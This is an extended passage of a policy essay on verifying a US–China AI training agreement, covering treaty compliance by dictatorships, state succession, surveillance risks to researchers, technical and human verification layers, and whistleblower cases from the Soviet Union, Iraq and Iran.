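#### Why dictatorships promise not to torture

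Vreeland (2008), in *Political Institutions and Human Rights*, asked why any dictatorship would join the Convention against Torture. By one of his two measures of torture, no dictatorship without torture ratified the convention between 1985 and 1996, while 3.4 per cent of those with occasional torture and 5.8 per cent of those with frequent torture did so each year.

He attributed the pattern to political parties. In a dictatorship that bans all opposition, people are so sure of punishment that few resist, so the regime needs less torture to stay in control. It also doesn't want to weaken that fear with a gesture against torture. A dictatorship that allows several parties makes the limits of dissent less clear. More people cross them and the police torture more, but the parties can also press for concessions, and signing a convention is an easy one to grant. In Cameroon, the average torture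 rating was 2.2 while President Paul Biya banned other parties and 4.4 after he legalised them.

In Vreeland's statistical tests, dictatorships with several parties were more than twice as likely to sign in a given year. After he accounted for parties, the level of torture no longer clearly predicted signing. Closed regimes may hide torture better, so he repeated his tests on torture using only dictatorships that later legalised parties, where earlier abuses were more likely to come to light. The link between parties and torture remained, though some estimates became less certain.

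The parts of the convention that dictators refused show how little they conceded by joining it. Of 122 dictatorships, 46 signed and 38 ratified it, but only five accepted both Article 21 and the article that lets individuals complain.

*Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* (Hollyer and Rosendorff, 2011) argues that authoritarian rulers sign the convention to show their opponents that they will fight hard to stay in power. The convention makes it easier to prosecute a torturer who has lost power, so a ruler who signs and goes on torturing has more to lose if he is defeated. The Monkey Cage (2010), a political science blog, presented this as an answer to a puzzle that Beth Simmons and others had raised: there was no evidence that foreign governments reward autocracies for signing, so the motive is probably domestic.

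Hollyer and Rosendorff found that regimes that tortured more were more likely to sign the convention against torture the following year, and that regimes that signed faced less opposition and lasted longer. This evidence fits their theory but doesn't prove it, because security may lead to signing instead of the other way round. A dictator who already expects to die in office has little to fear from a later prosecution. The theory also assumes that opposition leaders would see signing as a threat, but the parties Vreeland describes were asking their governments to sign.

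Under either explanation, a regime can sign an agreement for reasons unrelated to compliance. If China or the United States signed a clause against AI surveillance, that would be weak evidence that the surveillance would stop.

#### Where treaties do help

The average result could hide real effects in particular countries. Simmons argued in a 2009 book that a treaty helps when people have a reason to demand the rights it protects and some means of doing so. The treaty puts a subject on the political agenda, gives lawyers something to cite and makes organising easier. In stable democracies most people already have these rights, and in stable autocracies demanding them is too dangerous. She found the clearest improvements in countries between the two, many of them moving towards democracy.

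*Human Rights in a Globalizing World* describes a "paradox of empty promises", in which governments ratify human rights treaties for show, but campaigners then use the treaties' legitimacy to improve practice. *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations* treats a country's own courts as the main enforcer, so a government that ratifies a treaty and then tortures people takes a greater risk if its judges are effective. *Justice Lost* notes that the hopeful findings about treaties come from democratic and democratising states, and asks whether treaties can reform the worst abusers at all.

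The ratings may also mislead. Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that the people who write human-rights reports have become stricter over time. Suppose police in some country beat 100 prisoners in 1985 and 80 in 1995, but monitors uncovered 20 of the 1985 beatings and 60 of the 1995 beatings. The country's rating would get worse even though its conduct had improved. Since many more countries had ratified the convention by 1995, ratification would appear to be associated with more torture.

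Fariss built a statistical model that let the strictness of the yearly ratings change, and used records of mass killings and similar events as a fixed point of comparison. By this measure, respect for people's physical safety had improved since the 1980s, and ratifying the Convention against Torture was associated with better conduct. The correction assumes that the standard for recording killings stayed constant. It also uses killings to adjust ratings of torture, and a government can reduce one without the other. David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov made similar criticisms in 2018. Hathaway's calculation already allowed for a general trend over time, which would absorb some, but probably not all, of the growing strictness.

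Fariss gives a good reason to doubt that these treaties make governments behave worse. His results don't show that ratification caused the improvement, and they don't contradict Simmons's view that treaties are least likely to help in closed autocracies. On this evidence, a clause protecting Chinese citizens from AI surveillance would do little for them under the present leadership. It could become useful if it was still in force when the country opened up.

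### Obligations that outlive the government

A commitment made in a treaty would probably bind later governments, because a new government inherits the state's obligations. Iran's Islamic Republic is a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because the Shah's government ratified it in 1970, nine years before the revolution.

The Tinoco arbitration is the leading case on what an illegitimate ruler can do in a state's name. Federico Tinoco seized power in Costa Rica in January 1917 and ruled until August 1919. The next government passed a law cancelling his contracts and banknotes. Britain objected on behalf of the Royal Bank of Canada and a British-owned oil company. The two governments gave the dispute to William Howard Taft, the American chief justice, who decided it in 1923.

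Costa Rica argued that Tinoco had broken its constitution and that Britain itself had never recognised him. Taft held that neither point mattered, because Tinoco had actually governed the country and his acts could therefore bind it.

Costa Rica nevertheless won on both claims. Shortly before Tinoco left the country, the bank had supplied money that it knew was for his own expenses abroad and his brother's salary as a diplomat. Taft thought the bank could not expect the Costa Rican people to repay it. The oil concession failed because Tinoco had not followed his own constitution in granting it. The decision therefore makes it hard to disown a whole regime but easier to disown a particular act that served the ruler personally or broke the rules he governed under.

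#### Debts that served only the regime

Alexander Sack, an exiled Russian jurist, turned a similar idea into a doctrine in 1927. He argued that a debt is *odious*, and does not bind the next government, if a despot borrowed the money to strengthen his rule or repress the population. Later writers usually list three tests: the people did not consent to the loan, they did not benefit from it, and the lender knew both facts.

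Many people find the doctrine of odious debt fair, but states have been reluctant to accept it as law. South Africa's first democratic government kept paying the debts of the apartheid state. In 2004 Iraq's main government creditors agreed to cancel 80 per cent of what it owed them from Saddam Hussein's time, but without endorsing the doctrine. Lenders worry that any new government could call inconvenient debts odious, which would lead them to charge every poor country more to borrow. Seema Jayachandran and Michael Kremer proposed in 2006 that an international body should instead declare a regime odious in advance, so that banks would know not to lend to it.

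#### What a successor could disown

Neither the Lima statement nor the Shenzhen understanding is a treaty, so a successor could drop either one at once, although the other side might then drop its own promise.

A treaty with a training cap would be much harder to leave. The new government could use a withdrawal clause if the treaty had one, but it could not leave just because a dictator had signed. In a 1997 case about a dam on the Danube, Hungary argued that the fall of communism had changed the circumstances of a treaty it had concluded in 1977. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument. The Vienna Convention does make a treaty void if another state obtained it by the unlawful threat or use of force, and it lets a state reject a treaty if the other side bribed its negotiator.

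The odious-debt argument would apply poorly to a cap, because a limit that reduces the risk of a catastrophe benefits the population no matter who signed it. Citizens would be safer if the cap remained in force after a coup. The argument is stronger against a loan that a regime took out to buy AI systems for tracking its opponents, particularly if the supplier knew their purpose. An advance warning like the one Jayachandran and Kremer proposed might make companies hesitate to sell such systems on credit.

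A new government might also be unable to repair some of the damage. It could repeal a law that let the police monitor AI researchers, unless the treaty required the monitoring, but it could not be sure of recovering every copy of the files the police compiled.

### New powers over chips and researchers

An AI agreement may give a regime powers it did not have before. Under MIRI's draft, governments would track AI chips. They would also track the people able to do the forbidden research, partly through their intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are only thousands or tens of thousands of such people. A security service could use the same information to pressure a scientist who had criticised the government.

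Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse parts of their plan, but argue that continuing without an agreement carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. A halt would give societies time to create institutions to govern it.

The argument depends on the company keeping control of what it builds, which they consider unlikely. Suppose that developers build a superintelligence, that they have a 20 per cent chance of controlling it, and that the people in charge then have an even chance of using it to rule permanently. The risk of dictatorship by this route is 10 per cent. The 80 per cent chance of losing control is a strong reason for a halt, but it is unrelated to authoritarianism. On authoritarianism alone, the agreement is better only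 if its own powers create a risk below 10 per cent, or a less severe kind of repression. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is possible soon would put the risk from developers lower and find the argument weaker.

A halt would also leave today's tools of repression in place. The draft preserves existing AI, and a specialised face-recognition model can be trained with far less computation than the 10^22 FLOP at which monitoring begins. A halt would give a Chinese dissident some protection from more capable future systems, but not from the surveillance cameras already in use.

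The powers would add more in some countries than in others. China's government can already question its researchers and control their travel. In 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States. An agreement might give these existing practices an international justification. In the United States, regular official interviews about a scientist's unclassified work would be a much larger change.

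Scher and colleagues suggest three kinds of safeguard: shared control by several countries, narrowly defined powers and transparency. Their precedents for the powers are American, and include surveillance, export controls and limits on publishing nuclear research. In one abuse of surveillance, the National Security Agency secretly collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Ending the programme took Edward Snowden's leak of documents in 2013, a federal appeals court ruling in 2015 that Congress had never authorised it, and action by Congress that year. Chinese citizens have no comparable court, legislature or press. Shared control would not help them much either, since the draft's council would begin with only the United States and China, and neither has much reason to defend the other's citizens.

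Protecting researchers also conflicts with protecting everyone else. If training methods keep improving at their past rate, in about two and a half years a single H100 chip will be able to do what sixteen can do now. Eventually ordinary computers would be powerful enough to matter, and Scher and colleagues say that monitoring those would be morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Their proposed restriction on research, which would intrude on a few thousand people, is partly meant to keep governments from having a reason to watch millions.

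*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats abuse as a design problem. It warns that careless verification could expose secrets and centralise information and power. The paper would limit verification to projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, which leaves out almost every individual and small company. Both sides would vet monitoring devices extensively, and the devices would pass on as little sensitive information as possible. If a device could also shut chips down, several parties would have to approve its use, so that no government could use it alone against a domestic company it disliked.

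These limits are more promising than a general promise of transparency because they restrict what an official is able to do, not just what the rules allow. But the hardware still needs much more research. The methods that Baker and colleagues consider closest to ready rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work. An agreement signed soon would therefore depend on the methods that intrude most on researchers' lives.

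### What Europe's AI convention leaves out

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI was written to protect human rights, but Article 3 leaves most such powers outside the treaty's scope. The article excludes national defence and lets a country exempt activities that protect its national security interests. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

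An intelligence agency checking whether a lab had broken a training cap would almost certainly claim the security exemption. The training run itself would usually count as research. The convention requires security activities to respect international human-rights law and democratic institutions, but this mostly restates duties that countries already have.

Those duties can still be effective where a court enforces them. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the rights to privacy and free expression, because it lacked sufficient independent safeguards. The Court was applying the European Convention on Human Rights, which has no blanket exemption for security but does not bind the United States or China.

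Governments wanted the national security exemption in the AI convention, and some might not have signed without it. The treaty therefore covers a welfare office's use of AI more firmly than a spy agency's. Negotiators of a US–China agreement would face a stronger demand for such an exemption, since nearly everything in the agreement would concern national security.

### How citizens used a security bargain at Helsinki

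At least one bargain between hostile blocs included promises their citizens could use. On 1 August 1975, the leaders of 33 European states, the United States and Canada signed the Helsinki Final Act. The Soviet Union mainly wanted the West to accept the borders that the Second World War had left in eastern Europe. Western governments agreed that nobody should change those borders by force, and in return received promises about human rights, family visits and the movement of information.

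The Helsinki Final Act was a political commitment, not a treaty. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later wrote that several Politburo members had worried about its human-rights passages. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko reassured them that the Soviet government would decide for itself how to apply the passages at home.

The signatories of the Helsinki Final Act had agreed to publish the text, and Soviet newspapers printed it in full. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others formed a group in Moscow to document violations and send reports to the governments that had signed. Similar groups appeared in Ukraine, Lithuania and elsewhere. In January 1977 more than 240 Czechoslovaks, including the playwright Václav Havel, signed Charter 77, which asked their government to keep the promises it had made at Helsinki and in two United Nations covenants. Western diplomats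 read out individual cases at the follow-up conferences that the Final Act had set up.

The Final Act did not protect the people who quoted it. The Soviet authorities arrested Orlov in 1977 and sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile. By September 1982 so few members of the Moscow group were still free that it disbanded. About 51,000 Jews left the Soviet Union in 1979, but fewer than 1,000 did in 1984. Relations between Washington and Moscow had changed over those years, while the Final Act's promises on reuniting families had stayed the same.

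The political scientist Daniel Thomas argued in 2001 that the Final Act contributed to the end of communist rule because it gave dissidents a common language and made repression more damaging to governments' foreign relations. Dissidents' accounts support part of this, and several dissidents, including Havel, governed after 1989. The larger claim is harder to establish, because economic failure and Mikhail Gorbachev's refusal to send in troops would probably have shaken these governments without the Helsinki agreement. Romania also signed the Act and remained one of the harshest dictatorships in Europe until December 1989.

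The Helsinki Final Act helped people organise and drew foreign attention, but it did little to restrain the police for a decade or more. Even these limited effects depended on regular meetings where the subject came up again and on a published text, which the Shenzhen understanding lacks.

### Whether rights clauses would strengthen an AI agreement

The United States had tried a stricter approach to rights in the Soviet Union just before Helsinki. The Jackson–Vanik amendment, which became law in January 1975, withheld normal trade terms from communist countries that restricted emigration. The Soviet government considered this interference in its affairs and cancelled its 1972 trade agreement with the United States. Soviet Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975.

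The Soviet Union accepted human-rights promises that it thought it could ignore, but rejected a condition that would have required it to give something up. It also received a large concession at Helsinki. The two cases suggest that an American negotiator who wanted China to limit domestic surveillance would have to offer something of similar value, perhaps access to advanced chips, and would then have less to offer for a cap on training. The Trump administration has shown no sign of wanting such an exchange, and it might resist a matching limit on its own agencies.

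A rights clause could leave the citizens it was supposed to protect worse off if it prevented a cap that would have lowered the risk of a catastrophe. Cold War arms-control treaties contained nothing about Soviet prisoners and were still worth having. A broad chapter on human rights is therefore probably a poor condition for a first agreement between the United States and China, although a vague one might do little harm and be useful later, as the human rights provisions of the Helsinki Accords were.

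Narrower clauses are more likely to be enforced, especially when the agreement depends on them. Suppose an agreement guaranteed that researchers could speak to inspectors in private and without punishment. If Beijing imprisoned a researcher for doing so, Washington would lose information about Chinese compliance and would therefore have its own reason to object. Because the violation would harm the other state as well as the citizen, reciprocity would again help enforce the clause.

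Other useful limits would give foreign governments no such reason to enforce them. A rule that governments may use chip records only to check compliance would protect citizens, but the United States would lose nothing if Chinese police used the records against a dissident. Such a rule would work best if the monitoring equipment never collected people's names.

Even the guarantee for researchers has a gap. Washington could protest an arrest because it could see that one had happened. But a regime that has already made its researchers afraid to speak does not need to arrest anyone, and inspectors may hear the same reassuring answers in every interview.

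## Detecting violations where people cannot speak freely

Some methods of checking an AI agreement measure machines instead of questioning people, so they don't rely on researchers who may be afraid to talk. Most of these methods are not yet good enough to use against a government determined to hide violations, and most of the methods that are ready need people who are willing to talk.

### Six layers of verification

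Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle catch violations on its own. Three are technical. Security features inside AI chips could record what the chips do, network taps could intercept data passing between chips, and analogue sensors could measure physical quantities such as electric current from outside. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with lab staff, and national intelligence agencies.

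Inspectors would use the layers to check whether a lab has described its declared work accurately and whether it is also doing undeclared work, in a known data centre or a hidden one. The table roughly ranks the layers, starting with the one that depends least on the inspected regime and its citizens.

| Layer | Cooperation it needs from the regime | Freedom it needs for citizens | Readiness in late 2026 |
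|---|---|---|---|
| National intelligence | Little | Little, except for human sources | In use for decades |
| Analogue sensors | Access to data centres | None | Tested on single chips |
| Network taps | Access, and constant monitoring of the site | None | Designed but not built |
| Chip security features | Approved chips in every data centre | None | Basic versions exist, but none that is secure against a state |
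| Whistleblower programmes | Regular contact with staff, unless the whistleblower escapes abroad | A great deal | Could start within a year |
| Staff interviews | The regime has to produce the people | A great deal | Could start within a year |

A government might cooperate with verification by letting foreigners attach sensors to its chips, yet still imprison any engineer who speaks to them. In such a country, the technical layers of verification would be worth more than the human ones. The readiness estimates for whistleblowing and interviews come from Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). They thought the vast majority of the other approaches needed years of research.

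The three technical layers are also less independent than they look, because they all need access to data centres and a regime could disable them together by refusing entry. Baker and colleagues suggest that other governments could presume a violation from such a refusal, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. That presumption can be badly wrong. The governments that invaded Iraq in 2003 had treated its obstruction of inspectors as evidence of banned weapons, but no stockpiles were found.

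### How far the technical layers have come

Inspectors could use sensors to account for a data centre's computing. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100 chips. In 30 days they provide 7.2 million chip-hours, and if inspectors can match 6.8 million of those to permitted work, 400,000 are unexplained. At 40 per cent efficiency, that is enough for a training run of nearly 6 × 10^23 FLOP. This is below the cap of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft agreement, but a lab could pass the cap in two months. An error of about 6 per cent is therefore too large for a cap that low, and Baker and colleagues expect off-chip methods to work best where a small amount of undeclared computing doesn't matter much.

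The best recent result on sensors is in Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026). Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip, recorded 23.4 hours of current, and used a statistical model of permitted work to flag anything different. The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways that were absent from the data used to build it. When forbidden training alternated with permitted work, the model caught all 188 episodes, usually within about three seconds.

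The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to combine signals from many chips before accusing anyone. The experiment used a small AI model, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. The method also has a political weakness, because inspectors must first record permitted work on the operator's own chips. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the detector can later miss hidden training without any sign of failure. A regime would have to let inspectors control the recording closely.

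Network taps have reached the stage of a detailed design. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that handles all the data entering or leaving a data centre and computes a *hash* of it, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. Inspectors keep only the hashes. Later they pick some at random, and the lab must send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks them without showing them to the inspectors. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 random checks will catch at least one with probability

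1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 0.96.

The device is supposed to stop a lab that trains a forbidden model from getting the results out unnoticed. It would not prevent the training itself, and it works only if inspectors also watch the building for other ways the results could leave. Cankaya and colleagues think a few engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

Chip features would give inspectors the clearest view, but both sides would have to trust the chips. China and the United States each have reason to suspect a design from the other. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that found no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Such an adversary could plant a flaw during design or manufacture that nobody could repair later. In 2025, Scher and colleagues expected secure versions to take two to five years.

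Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the permission of the government they are monitoring. Scher and colleagues think that agencies could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are training.

Restrictions on research are even harder to check from outside. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the new methods behind two well-known models with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s per method. No known technique could reliably find every cluster of that size. Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify research limits and ranks whistleblowers first for secret projects.

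### How a whistleblower programme would work

Ordinary encrypted messaging doesn't protect an engineer whose employer controls her computer or has a camera pointed at her screen. Baker and colleagues would therefore have each lab regularly send its relevant staff to a nearby building secured by foreign inspectors. Everyone would go, and for the same length of time, so that a visit would not identify anyone as an informer. Some suppliers have around 100,000 employees, so they would have to send only those most likely to know something.

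In the building, the engineer would read what her employer had declared about her work, on a computer that the lab had provided. Someone from each side would stay in the room, but neither could see the screen. She could then tell the inspectors whether the declaration was true without revealing any code. This could expose a violation that she knew nothing about. If the declaration said that her team had used 2,000 chips in March and she knew it had used 500, the inspectors would want to know how the other 1,500 had been used.

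The lab might send impostors instead of its real staff. Inspectors could check visitors against published research and test whether they knew what their supposed jobs required, and an impostor might also reveal the deception himself. The two governments would agree in advance on what staff could disclose, and nobody could hand over models, data or code. To discourage people from making up claims, the programme would pay rewards only for claims that inspectors had confirmed independently.

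These arrangements do more to keep the conversation secret than to protect the engineer afterwards. If the US demands to see a particular building soon after the visits, Chinese officials will ask who knew about it. She may escape notice if 200 people knew, but probably not if only five did. Inspectors could hide the connection by waiting or by visiting several sites at once, but waiting would give the lab time to finish the training run.

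#### What past whistleblowers were like

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020. At least 87 per cent seemed to have acted partly for moral reasons, and 27 per cent had a financial motive, though few had any prospect of a reward. Between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation, and 13 per cent received death threats. About three-quarters of the cases were American, so most of these whistleblowers could turn to courts, newspapers and lawyers.

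Half of them first reported the problem inside their own organisation. That is reasonable if a manager is hiding something from the company's directors, but dangerous if the government ordered the violation. A Chinese engineer who followed the usual American pattern might alert the people who had planned it. A programme would have to teach staff to go to the inspectors first, which a regime might call disloyal even if it had agreed to the programme.

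Rewards can also attract bad information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, a financial regulator, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their reports. In the 2024 financial year it received about 25,000 tips and paid 47 people, according to Beri and Baker. A foreign inspectorate would also have to sort through its tips, but would be far less able to check them.

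### The chance that someone reports

A large violation involves many people, and any one of them might report it. If each of n insiders independently reports with probability q, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If each of 200 insiders independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63 per cent. It falls to about 10 per cent if there are only 20 insiders, or if fear cuts the chance for each of the 200 to 0.05 per cent.

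Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the developers' papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini to see how many people a large project involves. Scher and colleagues did the same for several Chinese models.

| Model | Named contributors | Chance of a report if q = 0.5% | Chance of a report if q = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 1,254 | 99.8% | 47% |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 529 | 93% | 23% |
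| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 287 | 76% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 199 | 63% | 9% |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 168 | 57% | 8% |

Companies use different criteria for listing contributors, and the lists leave out builders, electricians and suppliers who might notice an undeclared data centre. But a secret project would employ as few people as possible. OpenAI listed only 85 core contributors to GPT-4. A project with that many insiders would have a 35 per cent chance of being reported at the higher rate and a 4 per cent chance at the lower one. Automation may reduce the number of insiders further.

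Nobody has measured q. The 30 case studies can't supply it, because everyone in them did report.

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that insiders decide independently whether to report. Colleagues in a secret lab face the same police, the same background checks and the same news of what happened to the last person who talked. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that surveillance works and nobody reports. If it fails, each of the 200 insiders has a 5 per cent chance of reporting. Each person's overall chance of reporting is still 0.5 per cent, but the chance of at least one report falls from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent. Adding another 800 insiders would hardly change this, because none of them would report if surveillance worked.

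Silence is therefore weaker evidence of compliance in countries where people cannot speak freely. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a lab is cheating, and nobody reports anything. If cheating would have produced a report 63 per cent of the time, she should lower her estimate to about 14 per cent. If it would have done so only 10 per cent of the time, she should lower it only to about 28 per cent. This also makes it harder for a repressive government that is keeping its promise to show that it is, because its researchers' silence does little to clear it.

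### Asylum and the charge of recruiting defectors

Article X of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is meant to make it safer to report violations. It covers employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers, along with relatives and close associates who are at risk. Governments may not dismiss, threaten, prosecute or imprison them or restrict their movements, and secrecy clauses in their contracts don't apply to what they report. Whistleblowers must have confidential channels and the option to remain anonymous. Mistreating a whistleblower is itself a violation of the agreement. Countries that join must offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, supply travel documents and arrange a safe route out.

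Scher and Thiergart likewise recommend guaranteed asylum and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. Extending asylum to family matters because a regime may still be able to punish an engineer's parents in Shanghai when it can't reach her in Toronto.

A promise of asylum for whistleblowers is hardest to keep for those who need it most. An engineer has to leave the country to claim asylum, and the government she has accused can stop her from leaving. Safe passage would work for someone who was already abroad at a conference, or whose government wanted to prove that it had nothing to hide, but it would do little for an engineer at a military lab whose passport the authorities keep.

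Governments may also object that the scheme recruits defectors. Scher and colleagues concede that financial rewards could look like paying citizens to betray their countries. Their precedents for asylum make the resemblance obvious. A 1949 American law lets the CIA bring in up to a hundred people a year, with their families, for intelligence purposes. Another, from 1992, offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union with expertise in weapons and other advanced technology.

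The objection seems just as strong when the United States is the target. If China offered money and residence to OpenAI engineers who reported American violations, many members of Congress would call it espionage. The charge would have some merit, because an engineer who moved to Beijing would take with her everything else she knew about building AI.

The best answer is to separate reporting from emigration as far as possible. An engineer who can speak anonymously to inspectors during a routine visit may never need to leave. If she does, a neutral country could take her in, and a joint fund, rather than the rival's treasury, could pay her. Each government could also declare publicly that reporting a violation to the inspectors is lawful. These changes would make the scheme easier to defend, though a regime that intended to cheat would still call it treason. If a government rejected every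 version of the scheme, including those that kept its scientists away from its rival, that would be some evidence that it intended to cheat.

### What interviews can add

Unlike a whistleblower, who chooses to reveal a violation, someone in an interview may reveal one by accident, for example by contradicting a colleague about who worked where in June. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they inspect.

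Whether a researcher can speak freely depends heavily on who else is in the room. Scher and Thiergart want interviews held in neutral locations with guarantees of privacy and safety. The later draft by Scher and colleagues would let a researcher's home state oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by foreign interviewers. That would protect an American scientist from harassment by Chinese officials, but it would also let a Chinese official listen while a Chinese scientist decides whether to accuse the government. A lawyer chosen by the researcher from an international list could guard against misconduct without reporting to either state.

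Scher suggests funding research into better lie detection, although the US National Research Council found in 2003 that polygraphs had not proved reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend such research because governments could abuse the results. Even a much better test would wrongly flag many honest people. Suppose five of 1,000 researchers are lying, and a test catches 80 per cent of liars but also flags 10 per cent of honest people. It would flag four liars and about 100 honest researchers. Honest people in a police state have more reason than most to be nervous during an interview, so the test would probably flag an even larger share of them.

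### Who spoke in the Soviet Union, Iraq and Iran

#### Soviet biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 with no inspections. The Soviet Union had helped draft it, but secretly expanded its weapons programme through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet government blamed infected meat, and some respected Western scientists found that explanation plausible for years.

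Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris in October 1989. He was the first senior insider to describe the Soviet biological weapons programme to a Western government, 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. Britain and the United States believed him enough to confront Mikhail Gorbachev in private, but Soviet officials denied the charge to experts who visited in 1991. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States the next year and confirmed Pasechnik's account. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

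By Alibek's account, Biopreparat employed more than 30,000 people. If 30,000 independent insiders had an even chance of all staying silent for 14 years, each one's chance of speaking in a given year would be about one in 600,000. Many employees believed the cover story or knew only a small part of the work. But even if just 3,000 understood what they were doing, that chance would be about one in 60,000, or 0.002 per cent. The 0.5 per cent in the earlier calculation may be far too optimistic for a secret state project in a closed country.

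#### Iraq's weapons and its scientists

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq denied for four years that it had ever made biological weapons. Inspectors had already extracted a partial admission when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August 1995. The government feared what he would reveal, so it admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents and handed over hundreds of thousands of pages of documents.

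Kamel also told UN inspectors in Amman that Iraq had destroyed its weapons on his orders. American officials later cited his defection as proof that Iraq hid things from inspectors, but they left out this claim, which became public only in early 2003. With no future in exile, he returned to Iraq in February 1996 on a promise of pardon and died within days in an attack by his own clan.

In November 2002 the Security Council gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqi scientists in private and to take them abroad with their families. Hans Blix, the chief weapons inspector, said his organisation would not abduct anyone or act as a defection agency. Many scientists insisted on having an Iraqi official or a tape recorder in the room. By 7 March 2003, inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews and only ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms. Those who spoke generally said the weapons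 no longer existed. The American government argued that they were afraid to say anything else, and invaded less than two weeks later. American investigators then found no stockpiles, which confirmed what the scientists had said.

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer known by the codename Curveball, sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The United States used his story in its public case for war. He admitted in 2011 that he had made it up. The prospect of asylum can encourage both true and false reports, and governments may prefer the ones that fit what they already believe.

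Iraq's years of obstruction convinced many foreign officials that it was hiding weapons. Saddam had other reasons for obstructing inspectors, including a wish to keep Iran guessing. A refusal to cooperate is still suspicious, but it can't show by itself what, if anything, a regime is hiding.

#### Natanz

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, told a press conference in Washington about a secret nuclear site at Natanz. The group said its information came from sources inside Iran. Others have suggested that a foreign intelligence service supplied it, and American agencies probably knew of the site already. Construction had begun about two years earlier, though Iran had been working on centrifuges to enrich uranium since the 1980s.

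Many governments distrusted the exile group because the United States listed its main member organisation as terrorist. Its claim about Natanz was nevertheless easy to check. Independent analysts found the site on satellite images within months, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency saw about 160 centrifuges there in February 2003. Several of the group's later claims did not hold up. The agency also used images and documents from member states in the Iranian case, which Scher and colleagues cite as a reason to include national intelligence in an AI agreement.

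### From a report to evidence

In all three countries, the information that changed foreign governments' minds came late and from people outside the regime's reach. Soviet and Iranian scientists needed years to build their programmes, so a late report could still affect what happened next. But a forbidden training run might take three months, and a regime can copy the finished model to another site in an afternoon. A report after 14 years would be useless, and one after four months might help other governments punish the violation but not undo it.

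Other governments also have to believe a report for it to raise the chance of punishment. Suppose a regime would gain 10 by cheating and would feel only a fifth of a penalty of 100, or 20. If there is a 63 per cent chance that someone reports the cheating, and other governments always believe and act on such reports, the regime's expected loss is 12.6, so it complies. If they believe only half of the reports, the expected loss falls to 6.3 and the regime cheats.

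Foreigners believed the exiles about Natanz because they could see the site for themselves. The draft by Scher and colleagues provides for *challenge inspections*, in which a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours. Each country could face up to 20 a year. But the Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own labs. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but Scher notes that no member has ever requested one. Whistleblowers who risk prison to report a site would therefore have good reason to wonder whether anyone would inspect it.

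Human sources and sensors would be more useful together. An engineer could tell inspectors which data centre to look at and in which weeks, and inspectors could then check her account against the stored records of electric current. They would not have to rely on a defector's word, and the regime would have a way to disprove a lie like Curveball's. The records would also let inspectors act on a vague tip without revealing how much the engineer had known.

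### Inspection by citizens

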